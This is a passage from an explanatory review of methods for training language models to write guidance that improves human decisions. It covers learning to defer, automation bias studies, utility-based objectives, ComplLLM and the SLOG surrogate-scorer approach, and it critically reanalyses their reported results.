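# Training language models to write guidance that improves human decisions, using learned scorers and preference fine-tuning

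## Guidance for human decisions, and why labels for it are expensive

Language models can write guidance, a short text that helps a person (the decision maker) decide about a particular case without stating the decision. Guidance might describe what a doctor should look for in a scan, or list the features of a message that a reader should check again. Training a model to write better guidance means adjusting it so that people make better decisions after reading its text. Researchers measure decision quality by accuracy or by a value assigned to each right or wrong decision. Measuring it takes a great many human decisions, and much of the work in this field tries to reduce that number.

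### Verdict, deferral, guidance

Suppose a doctor must decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. A machine could give a verdict, which the doctor accepts or overrules. It could instead sort the incoming scans, deciding some itself and handing the others to the doctor. Or it could describe a hazy patch low in the right lung and a blurred diaphragm outline beneath it, and leave the doctor to interpret them. Other arrangements lie in between. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a study of how people spot fake hotel reviews, set out six levels of real-time machine help along a spectrum from full human agency to full automation.

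Showing people a machine's verdict makes them less accurate when the verdict is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that correct machine feedback raised the accuracy of people reading radiographs by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger drop in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Where the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a product in clinical use, so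 the figures may not carry over to practice. Psychologists call the tendency to cling to a first impression anchoring bias, and it is usually called automation bias when the impression comes from a machine.

Sorting the scans between machine and doctor goes by the name of learning to defer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the formulation to Madras and colleagues in 2018, and it builds on older work on classifiers that may decline to answer at a fixed price. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions: a classifier $h$, which predicts a label, and a rejector $r$, which determines whether the classifier or the expert answers. If $m$ is the expert's answer and every mistake costs the same, the loss to minimise is

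$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

The system's loss counts the classifier's errors on the scans it labels and the doctor's errors on the rest. The best rejector sends a scan to the doctor whenever the doctor is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. If the classifier gives its best label a 70% probability, and doctors get such scans right 75% of the time, the scan goes to the doctor. Training the classifier and rejector together lets a classifier of limited capacity specialize in the scans that doctors get wrong.

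### The argument for guidance

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, proposed learning to guide as an alternative to deferral: the machine writes guidance for every case and the human makes every decision. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, set out the case against deferral at more length. They object that deferral sends each case to exactly one party. Where the machine answers, people tend to accept its answer because of anchoring. Where it abstains, typically on the hardest cases, the doctor gets no help. Deferral can raise average accuracy over all scans, since each party takes the ones it is better at. But no single decision draws on both the doctor and the machine, so none can be better than what one of them would have reached alone.

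The point about hard cases largely holds. Mozannar and Sontag's rule gives the doctor the scans on which the doctor does at least as well as the classifier. Some of these may be easy for a doctor who has the patient's history, which the classifier may lack, but the method does not help the doctor with any of them.

The objection about anchoring is weaker, because in strict deferral no doctor looks at the scans the machine keeps, so its answers can't anchor a doctor's judgment. Mozannar and Sontag explicitly separate their setting from one in which an expert accepts or rejects a classifier's decision. The objection does apply when a human has to review the machine's answers, and Banerjee and colleagues note that governments increasingly require such oversight in high-stakes uses.

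They also claim that learning to guide prevents automation bias because the human takes all decisions "by construction". But making every decision doesn't guarantee that the human thinks independently, since guidance can give the answer away. In their X-ray example, the guidance names pathologies visible in the scan and the doctor must determine which pathologies the patient has, so a hurried doctor could copy them into the diagnosis. Their experiments do not settle whether guidance prevents automation bias, because a classifier played the doctor in most of them and a single pulmonologist took part in the remaining one.

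*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) provides better evidence for leaving out the verdict. Participants were asked which of two meals contained more of some nutrient. In one condition they saw a relevant fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, but no recommendation. With the fact, people closed 0.42 of the gap between their own earlier performance and a perfect score, compared with 0.16 without help. They also did better on later questions about the same food concept, a benefit that did not appear in a companion experiment where a recommendation accompanied the fact. So people do seem to think harder when they must reach the answer themselves. But the simulated assistant was always right, and the study left overreliance, the habit of following a machine's help when it is wrong, for later work. The fact can also reveal which answer the assistant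 favours, since anyone who believes that avocados are a significant source of fat can apply this to a meal containing avocado.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how doctors respond when the help they get is wrong. The study gave 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays with a machine verdict, sometimes adding a written explanation, a heat map of the relevant image regions, or both. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with a written explanation alone than with a heat map alone. When the verdict was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the machine than they were without any explanation. Every condition included a verdict, so the study does not measure the effect of guidance by itself, but it suggests that a text can lead doctors towards a wrong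 answer even when most of its statements are true.

Researchers have also not settled how much the guidance should contain. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) object in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* that earlier guidance lumps together information about every possible outcome and is hard to digest. Their method selects which outcomes to write about, with a statistical cap on the false negative rate. A shorter list of outcomes is easier to read, but it also comes closer to telling the reader what to decide.

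### The objective in symbols

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) formally states what the training should achieve. The text it calls an explanation serves as guidance here. Let $x$ be the case (for instance, the scan), $y$ the truth about it, $e$ the guidance, and $a$ the action the decision maker takes. A utility function $U(a,y)$ gives the value of taking action $a$ when the truth is $y$.

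Two further symbols describe the model and the people. The guidance policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every text it might write about $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. $P_H(a\mid x,e)$ is the probability that a person from the target population takes action $a$ after seeing the case and the guidance. The objective is the expected utility of human decisions under the policy:

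$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{e}\pi_\theta(e\mid x)\sum_{a}U(a,y)\,P_H(a\mid x,e)\Big]$$

The sums run over every text the model might write and every action a person might take. $J$ is the average score from repeatedly drawing a case with a known truth from the collection $D$, having the model write guidance for it, showing both to a person, and scoring the person's decision against the truth. If $U$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, $J$ is the share of correct decisions. A hospital might prefer to give a correct call 1, a false alarm 0 and a missed pneumonia −4. For a patient who has pneumonia, if 70% of doctors catch it with the guidance, the guidance then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5. If 80% catch it, the guidance scores 0.

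The formula depends on the people making the decision, through $P_H$, so the best guidance for medical students may differ from the best guidance for radiologists. It doesn't include the machine's own diagnosis, so a model that is excellent at diagnosis can still score badly if its text doesn't help doctors decide better. This aim predates guidance from language models. *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2019) describes training a machine to present its inputs in whatever form lets people decide well, with a proxy model of the human inside the training loop.

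$P_H$ is also the obstacle to ordinary neural network training, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the score, then moves the weights in the direction of improvement. That computation cannot pass through a person, so Banerjee and colleagues describe the human step as not differentiable. No one can look $P_H$ up either. The direct way to estimate it is to show people the case with the guidance and count what they decide.

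### How a model learns from comparisons

Fine-tuning is further training, for a narrower purpose, of a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same request and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these marks. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model gives each a numerical score, and training raises the probability of text like the high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

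Most such methods also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Without it, the model being trained can drift toward odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Shu and colleagues, for example, start with two identical copies of a language model, then train one and freeze the other.

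For guidance, a preference pair consists of two texts about the same X-ray, and the one that leads to better decisions should be labeled as preferred. In standard RLHF, raters instead compare the responses themselves, and, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, the decisions that people go on to make play no part. A rater can judge in a minute which text reads better, but learning which one helps doctors requires collecting the doctors' decisions.

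### What one comparison costs

Suppose that 60% of doctors would decide correctly about a certain X-ray with one version of the guidance and 50% with another. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of decisions needed for each version:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a study of this kind would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that four in five such studies would detect the real difference. With $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.5$, the formula gives about 385 decisions per version, or 770 for the pair, and this number rises steeply as the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ narrows. Shu and colleagues spent four months collecting 21,263 decisions on a task that needs no medical training, which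 would be enough for 27 such comparisons.

| Correct decisions with each version | Decisions per version | Comparisons that 21,263 decisions would settle |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 116 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 27 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 | 6 |

Recruiting enough doctors is a bigger obstacle than the time they spend reading. Participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues took 42.8 seconds per X-ray when it came with a written explanation, so 770 readings would take a little over nine hours. But a doctor who has already judged an X-ray with one version of the guidance can't judge it independently with the other, and repeated answers from the same person wouldn't count as separate evidence. The 770 decisions therefore require 770 doctors, all looking at the same X-ray, while Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 participants for their whole study.

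Nobody collects data that way. The dataset of Shu and colleagues averages 3.9 decisions for each combination of a case and its guidance. With four decisions per version and true rates of 60% and 50%, the better version wins about 48% of the time, the worse one wins about 26%, and the rest are ties. A single label of this kind is close to worthless, but many together are useful. When there is a winner, it is the better version about two times in three, so a model that learns from thousands of such results can average out much of the error. The figure of 385 applies to near-certainty about one pair, which training does not strictly need.

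Measuring a guidance policy's average effect across cases takes far fewer human decisions than comparing two texts on each case. If one policy yields 60% correct decisions across all X-rays and another 50%, several hundred decisions per policy, each on a different scan, would usually be enough to tell them apart. This is a good way to test a finished model, but it gives little help in deciding which of two texts is better for a particular scan, as a preference pair requires.

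One solution is to pool information across cases. For example, guidance that gives the exact location of a shadow may help doctors on many different scans. Each scan contributes only a few decisions, but together they can reveal this pattern. A model that has learned the pattern, called a surrogate scorer, can score guidance for a scan even if no doctor has made a decision on it. SLOG, the method of Banerjee and colleagues, fits a surrogate scorer to a modest number of quality ratings and then uses it to train the guidance model. Pooling relies on the assumption that whatever helped on the scans in the data will also help on new scans and with newly written guidance, and a handful of decisions per scan is too few to check this case by case.

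## Choosing what the guidance is scored on

A surrogate scorer learns to predict whatever measure is recorded in its training data, so developers must choose that measure before collecting the data. The most direct choice is the utility of people's decisions. It is easier to measure whether readers like or trust the guidance, how an expert rates it, or whether the model that wrote it can get the case right itself. Developers who measure decisions must also decide whether some errors count more than others, and whether to credit guidance for telling readers things they already knew.

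### Liking and trust

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's opinions of a machine's help predict how well they decide with it. In the main experiment, 102 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. For 65 of them, the recommendation came with an explanation. On half the questions, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and on the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

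People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed photographs (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred the ingredients. When the recommendation was right, they were about equally accurate with the ingredients (81%) and the photographs (78%). When it was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredients and 63% with the photographs. Choosing by preference would therefore have favored the version that left people less able to catch mistakes. Accuracy over all the questions did not differ significantly between the two versions, so counting correct decisions would not have revealed this weakness either.

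Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They then asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions, and eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made people examine the explanations more closely. If so, ratings of guidance have a similar weakness, because a person asked to rate a text probably reads it more carefully than a doctor with a queue of scans.

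Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its help. Their 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient on a quarter of the questions. The forcing designs made people make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

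| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The paper concludes that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings fit this conclusion, but the differences in trust and preference between forcing and plain explanation were not statistically significant. Better evidence comes from the correlations, which show that participants who trusted or preferred their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people also preferred having the AI to working alone, and they were more accurate with it. How much people like a system seems to reflect whether its help is useful at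 all, but not how well they cope with its errors.

Later studies have mostly tested cognitive forcing itself, with mixed results. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) had people write their own response before seeing the AI's. People relied on the AI less with this step than without it, but the step did not solve the problem of reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Neither result supports using liking as a measure of decision quality. All these experiments showed people an AI's answer, so they are only indirect evidence about guidance that leaves the answer out.

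How much people like the guidance is a defensible measure of whether they will use it at all, and doctors get no benefit from text they skip. It can also help choose between texts that lead to equally good decisions.

### Expert ratings and the model's own accuracy

An expert can check whether guidance is true and whether it leaves out something important, which the intended reader often can't do. But the expert has to guess what a less experienced person will do with the text. A radiologist may rate a terse note about a blurred diaphragm outline highly because she knows what it implies, while a student gets nothing from it. Expert ratings make most sense where the true answer becomes known late or never. They are also a useful check where decisions can be measured, because a false statement in the guidance may still lead people to the right answer.

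Guidance can also be scored on the model's own accuracy, which is even easier to measure. The model writes its guidance and then answers, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. This rewards text that is useful to the model, which may not be useful to people. Shu and colleagues had leading language models, which are good at recognising AI-written text, write guidance for people attempting the same task. The people were right 51.3% of the time, close to chance. Training a model on an AI judge's preferences also left people at about 51%. A model's accuracy is still a reasonable filter, since a model that cannot tell pneumonia from a healthy lung is unlikely to direct a doctor to the right part of the scan.

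### Unequal costs

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose doctors read the same 100 chest X-rays with one of two pieces of guidance, and 20 of the patients have pneumonia. Guidance A is to look for a dense shadow with clear borders, and guidance B adds faint haze. Suppose also that missing a case of pneumonia does ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

| | Guidance A | Guidance B |
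|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia caught, out of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| False alarms, out of 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 82% |
| Total cost (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) | 64 | 36 |

Guidance A scores higher on accuracy, but B scores higher on utility. The exact ratio of ten doesn't matter much here, because B has higher utility whenever a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

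The better choice also depends on how many patients have pneumonia. If doctors keep the same rates of catches and false alarms, A has the lower total penalty again once fewer than about 7% of patients have it. On a test set where half the patients have pneumonia, B is better even on accuracy, at 85% to A's 82.5%. Such balanced sets are common in research. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm on one of these sets, calling every scan pneumonia gives a penalty of 50 per 100 patients, compared with 60 for B. A model trained on that score could do well by writing guidance that alarms doctors about every patient. Developers therefore need to base both the penalties and the share of sick patients on the place where people will use the guidance.

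When a decision has only two options and the truth about a case is known, the text that leads more people to the right answer has the higher utility, whatever the penalty for each kind of error. Preference labels for pairs of texts about a single X-ray are therefore the same whether they are based on accuracy or on ten-to-one penalties. The penalties can affect training only if pairs about sick patients carry more weight than pairs about healthy ones.

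Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give an example utility function for a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between the two. The doctor should then order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds $\epsilon$. The score for no biopsy is constant because nobody learns whether an untested patient was ill. The same gap would affect data collected to train a scorer. When people disagree about how bad each error is, they suggest comparing kinds of help across a whole class of utility functions. If one kind is at least as good as the others under every function in the class, the disagreement doesn't affect which one to choose. In the X-ray example, neither piece of guidance would be at least as good as the other under every function.

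Plain accuracy is defensible when both kinds of error cost about the same and the cases resemble those people will meet in practice.

### Gain over what the reader already knows

If guidance is scored on how accurately doctors read an X-ray with it, guidance for an X-ray that every doctor reads correctly anyway gets a perfect score without helping. Subtracting doctors' accuracy without guidance corrects for this. The ranking of two texts about the same X-ray stays the same, since the same amount is subtracted from both scores. The correction matters when deciding whether to show guidance at all, and when comparing guidance across X-rays, because easy ones would otherwise make weak texts look good.

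Another approach measures the information in the guidance. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reader who knows how often disease occurs with each combination of evidence and always takes the best action. They value a piece of information by how much it raises this reader's expected utility. They prove that an explanation computed from a case and a model's prediction has no value to an ideal reader who has both, because that reader could work it out alone. Such an explanation can only help people who don't make full use of the case and the prediction.

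They therefore separate three quantities. The first is the most an ideal reader could gain from the case, which shows whether a task leaves room for help. The second is how much of that gain people miss when they decide without help. The third is the change in people's decisions when they receive the explanation, and only this can show that the help worked.

People can leave much of the available information unused. In an experiment that *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses, an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions reached only 30%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that an AI's value to its user depends on what the two know jointly, which a benchmark score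 does not measure. A very accurate model that errs on the same scans as a doctor may help that doctor less than a weaker model that errs on different ones.

### ComplLLM

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, turned the ideal reader into a training signal. Their language model reads a document, such as a radiology report, alongside an existing recommendation, such as an image model's estimate of heart disease. It then lists findings ("signals") from the document that add something to the recommendation. If $z$ is the recommendation, $s$ the list of signals and $y$ the truth, the value of the signals is

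$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat U(s,z;\,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat U(z;\,y)\big]$$

where $\hat U$ is the payoff of the decision that an ideal reader would make from the information before the semicolon. Suppose the image model gives a patient a 40% risk, so the ideal reader, who is aiming for accuracy, decides against heart disease. The report mentions an enlarged heart, which raises the risk to 70% and reverses the decision. If the patient is ill, the signal has turned a wrong decision into a right one. A finding that only moved the risk to 45% would earn nothing.

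Training begins with a language model that lists the findings in every document and marks where each one occurs. A regression then estimates how the findings and the recommendation together predict the truth. For each training case, the method picks the smallest set of findings that most improves the ideal reader's payoff, or an empty set if nothing improves it enough. The language model first learns to reproduce these sets, then goes through reinforcement learning, which compares each list's score with the average of 12 lists for the same case. A list scores in proportion to how much it improves the ideal reader's payoff. Findings that do not occur in the document score zero, and an empty list gets the full score when no findings would improve the payoff enough.

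On three real tasks, the signals would raise an ideal reader's accuracy from 81.9% to 83.9% on heart disease, from 84.7% to 87.8% on whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, and from 62.7% to 69.2% on whether a conference accepted a paper. Two physicians who examined the heart signals mostly found them consistent with what they knew, though one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems.

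The test on people used the toxicity task. Each of 232 participants judged 28 conversations, seven under each of four conditions. One condition showed only a label from one group of annotators. The other three added ComplLLM's signals, signals from an older method, or a direct prediction from a model trained for accuracy. Participants were right 60.9% of the time with ComplLLM's signals, 49.8% with the label alone, 48.0% with the older method's signals and 48.2% with the direct prediction. The direct prediction carried the most information for an ideal reader but did not improve real participants' accuracy, which is a strong argument against scoring guidance by information content alone.

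The 11-point improvement is large, but the baseline is strangely low. Across the test data, the annotators' label was right 84.7% of the time, so participants who copied it should have done far better than any of the four groups, unless the study's conversations were unusually hard. People evidently gave the label little weight. The experiment therefore supports short, specific signals over bare predictions, but it is weaker evidence about how to complement a recommendation that people rely on.

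Information gain is a defensible target when the reader has little time and already has a good source of advice, and when a later test shows that people can use what the model adds.

### Tasks without a ground truth

Two of ComplLLM's tasks use a human judgment as the ground truth. For toxicity it is the majority vote of all annotators, and for papers it is the decision of the area chair, the senior reviewer who rules on a submission. In the toxicity task, the label that participants saw came from Asian women of the millennial generation with at least a college degree. Where these women disagreed with the majority, the method treats their label as an error and trains the model to find what they missed. This is reasonable if a company wants moderators to apply its users' majority view, but hard to defend if the question is whether a message harms the people it is about, since a minority may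 notice harm that the majority misses.

The framework of Guo, Ustun and Hullman requires a true state that someone can define and that is uncertain when the person decides. Some tasks meet this requirement only after a delay, as when a hospital waits for a laboratory result. Others never meet it, such as deciding whether to accept a job in another city, which has no correct answer that an outsider could write down. Scoring such a decision by agreement with a panel would measure conformity. A developer could instead have experts check the guidance for errors and omissions, and ask people months later whether they are content with what they chose. Later satisfaction is still a subjective rating, but it rates the outcome, and for a personal choice it may be the closest available measure of decision quality.

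### Different people, different help

An average can hide large differences between readers. In the toxicity experiment, about one participant in six gained nothing from ComplLLM's signals or did worse with them, if the benefit follows the bell curve that the statistical model assumes. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The change among the other participants, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Personalising guidance helps when the best text differs from person to person. Differences in benefit alone don't justify it, because one text can be the best available for everyone while helping some people more than others.

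Modiste, a 2025 tool described in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, tests this idea for forms of help in general. It learns about each person from scratch. It shows them a case with one form of help, records whether they answer correctly, and updates its estimate of their error rate with that help on similar cases. For the next case, it picks the form with the lowest estimated error, with some allowance for trying forms it has less data on.

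The researchers tested Modiste on 80 people. Thirty of them identified animals in images. The researchers had corrupted the images so that people did best alone on some animals, with a model's prediction on others, and with a consensus of annotators on the rest. The better of two versions of Modiste led to fewer errors than any fixed form of help or a policy learned from other people. But the corruption was the same for everyone, so much of this advantage probably came from fitting the help to the image rather than the person.

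The other 50 participants answered questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, either alone or with an early language model's answer. Most did better with the model's answers in all four subjects, and Modiste only matched the policy of always showing them. Modiste did learn not to show the model's answers to mathematics questions, where the model was weak, to some people who were strong at mathematics.

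These results support personalising when readers have different strengths and the forms of help have different weaknesses, but they are harder to apply to written guidance. Modiste chose among two or three forms of help and needed 60 to 100 decisions from each person, with the correct answer known immediately after each one. A guidance model can write any number of texts about a scan, and a hospital may wait days for a diagnosis. Training separate versions for broad groups, such as students and specialists, would need far less data from each reader, provided that the groups differ in which guidance helps them.

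## Learning a scorer from a few ratings and training against it

SLOG (Surrogate-based Learning to Guide) trains a guidance model with a surrogate scorer fitted to a small number of ratings. Banerjee and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 workshop paper and developed it in a longer 2024 paper, whose fourth version appeared in March 2026. Both the method and the evidence changed considerably over that time.

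### From ratings to a scorer

SLOG starts from a captioner, a model already trained to describe images in words. The chest X-ray experiments use captioners trained on radiology reports, which usually contain findings that describe what is visible in the scan and an impression that gives the radiologist's conclusions. The captioner writes findings as guidance, and a doctor who reads them should reach the diagnoses given in the impression.

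In the 2023 design, each round has four steps:

1. The captioner writes guidance for a small set of X-rays.
2. The decision maker gives each text a score for how much it helps with the decision.
3. Developers fit the surrogate to predict these scores from the text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the captioner.
4. They freeze the surrogate and fine-tune the captioner to write texts with higher predicted scores.

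The cycle then repeats. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so developers have to refit the surrogate in every round, but this takes little compute compared with fine-tuning the captioner.

The later versions changed the surrogate in two ways, one of which was to give it an embedding of the image as well as the text. A sentence like "there is no pleural effusion" can help a doctor with one scan and mislead them with another. A surrogate given only the text can't tell these cases apart, so it can only reward wording that tends to go with good scores.

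The ratings also became more detailed. Instead of one overall score, each text gets a separate rating for each of 14 possible labels, such as edema or an enlarged heart. The rating $q_j$ is 1 if the reader decided correctly about label $j$ and 0 otherwise. The surrogate outputs a probability $\hat q_j$ that the decision will be correct, and learns by minimising the average cross-entropy:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{14}\sum_{j=1}^{14}\big[q_j\log\hat q_j+(1-q_j)\log(1-\hat q_j)\big]$$

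If the reader is right about edema, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the summed loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3. Separate ratings for each condition give the surrogate more information than a single score. For example, when a text leads the reader to the right answer on edema and the wrong one on pneumonia, the surrogate can learn which part of the text worked.

### The augmented loss

Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned the captioner with what they call an augmented loss. In the 2023 version it is

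$$\mathcal{L}(g,D)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,G,z,q)\sim F}\big[-s(z)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a language model. It is large when the captioner $g$ gives a low probability to the words that radiologists wrote about the scans in $D$. In the second term, $F$ is the set of rated examples, each with a scan $x$, guidance $G$, its embedding $z$ and its rating $q$. The surrogate's score, $s(z)$, has a minus sign because training minimizes the loss.

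In the same notation, the later loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(g,D)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(x,z)\big]$$

The main difference is that the surrogate now scores guidance for every scan in the training set, including all those without ratings.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the surrogate's score matters relative to the ordinary text loss. Training minimizes the text loss minus $\lambda$ times the score. Suppose one captioner has a text loss of 50 and an average score of 0.3, and another has a text loss of 52 and an average score of 0.6. With $\lambda=10$, the totals are 47 and 46, so the second captioner is better. With $\lambda=0$, the first is better, and SLOG becomes ordinary fine-tuning on radiologists' reports. Banerjee and colleagues use $\lambda=0$ as a control. The January 2025 version set $\lambda$ to 10.

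The text term has a similar role to the reference model in RLHF, but it keeps the captioner's output close to what radiologists wrote rather than to the captioner's own earlier output.

Training also has to work out how each weight in the captioner affects the surrogate's score. Words get in the way of this calculation, since a captioner either writes "effusion" or doesn't, and a small change in a weight usually changes no word at all. SLOG avoids the problem by passing the embedding to the surrogate instead of the words. Both networks are smooth functions, so the chain rule gives the effect of the captioner's weights $\theta$ on the score:

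$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is the direction the embedding would have to move to score higher, and the second is how changing each weight moves the embedding. Reinforcement learning uses only the score of a finished text, so it has to find that direction by trial and error. This is why Banerjee and colleagues describe SLOG as a variant of RLHF that drops reinforcement learning for efficiency. They don't compare it experimentally with RLHF or direct preference optimisation, so the efficiency gain is plausible but untested.

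Because the surrogate scores an embedding rather than the words the doctor reads, fine-tuning could move the embedding to a place that scores well while the words stay much the same. The 2023 design partly guards against this by refitting the surrogate in every round. The January 2025 version fits the surrogate once and then fine-tunes the captioner for ten passes through the data, so the surrogate scores embeddings from a captioner that has changed since the ratings were collected.

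### The first results

The 2023 papers tested only the surrogate, using part of a public collection of 377,100 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They left evaluating the quality of the guidance for later work.

The papers computed what they call human judgments from radiologists' reports, and no person rated anything. Each condition counted 1 if the report described it as present, −1 if the report ruled it out, and 0 if the report left it unclear or didn't mention it. The rating was the sum, so a report with three conditions present and two ruled out scored 1. A report that ruled out five conditions scored −5, lower than the 0 a blank report would get, even though a doctor learns a lot from a text that reliably rules out five conditions. The rating measures how ill the patient appears in the report, and a captioner trained to raise it would learn to report more disease.

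In addition, the ratings were of the radiologist's text, while the surrogate received the embedding of the captioner's text about the same scan. To account for this, Banerjee and colleagues gave more weight to cases where the two texts were similar.

Even as a prediction of this count, the result is unclear. The error on new cases, measured as a root mean square error (RMSE), was 0.1828, which Banerjee and colleagues describe as "well within the variance" of the ratings, given as 0.1817. The share of the variation that a surrogate explains is

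$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\text{variance}}$$

If 0.1817 really is the variance, the surrogate explains $1-0.0334/0.1817$, or 82%, of it, which would be very good. But an RMSE is normally compared with a standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If 0.1817 is the standard deviation, the variance is 0.0330 and the surrogate explains −1% of it, meaning it would do slightly worse than giving every text the average rating. The workshop paper used about twice as many cases and leads to the same two possible answers.

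| | Preprint | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 7,374 | 13,753 |
| Test cases | 1,627 | 3,073 |
| Test error (RMSE) | 0.1828 | 0.1744 |
| Reported "variance" | 0.1817 | 0.1701 |
| Variation explained, if it is a variance | 82% | 82% |
| Variation explained, if it is a standard deviation | −1% | −5% |

The second reading seems more likely. A surrogate that has learned nothing has an RMSE close to the standard deviation, and the two reported numbers are close to each other in both papers. If the second number were a variance, that would have to be a coincidence each time. The size of the numbers also supports the second reading. The errors are so small that the researchers must have rescaled the counts, though they don't say to what range. If the range was 0 to 1, a variance of 0.1817 would mean a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the maximum possible value of 0.5. Nearly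 all the reports would then need values near 0 or 1, which would be odd for a sum over 14 labels.

Neither reading supports the conclusion that simple models can generalise "human judgments of textual guidance", because there were no such judgments in the data.

### Results with a simulated doctor

From 2024, the ratings came from decisions, but a model made those decisions. Banerjee and colleagues trained a small neural network to stand in for the doctor. It takes a scan and a text and marks each of the 14 labels as present, absent or unclear. It learned from radiologists' findings, paired with diagnoses that the program CheXpert had extracted from the impressions. To simulate a shortage of labels, the researchers gave it only 10% of the training cases.

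They then rated the simulated doctor's diagnoses by checking them against CheXpert's. They used cross-validation, training the simulated doctor on some cases and rating its diagnoses on the others, because its accuracy would be inflated on cases it had trained on. The simulated doctor read both the captioner's texts and the radiologists' own, which gave the surrogate examples of weak and strong guidance.

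The main measure is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the reported conditions that are really there, with recall, the share of the real conditions that the reader reports:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

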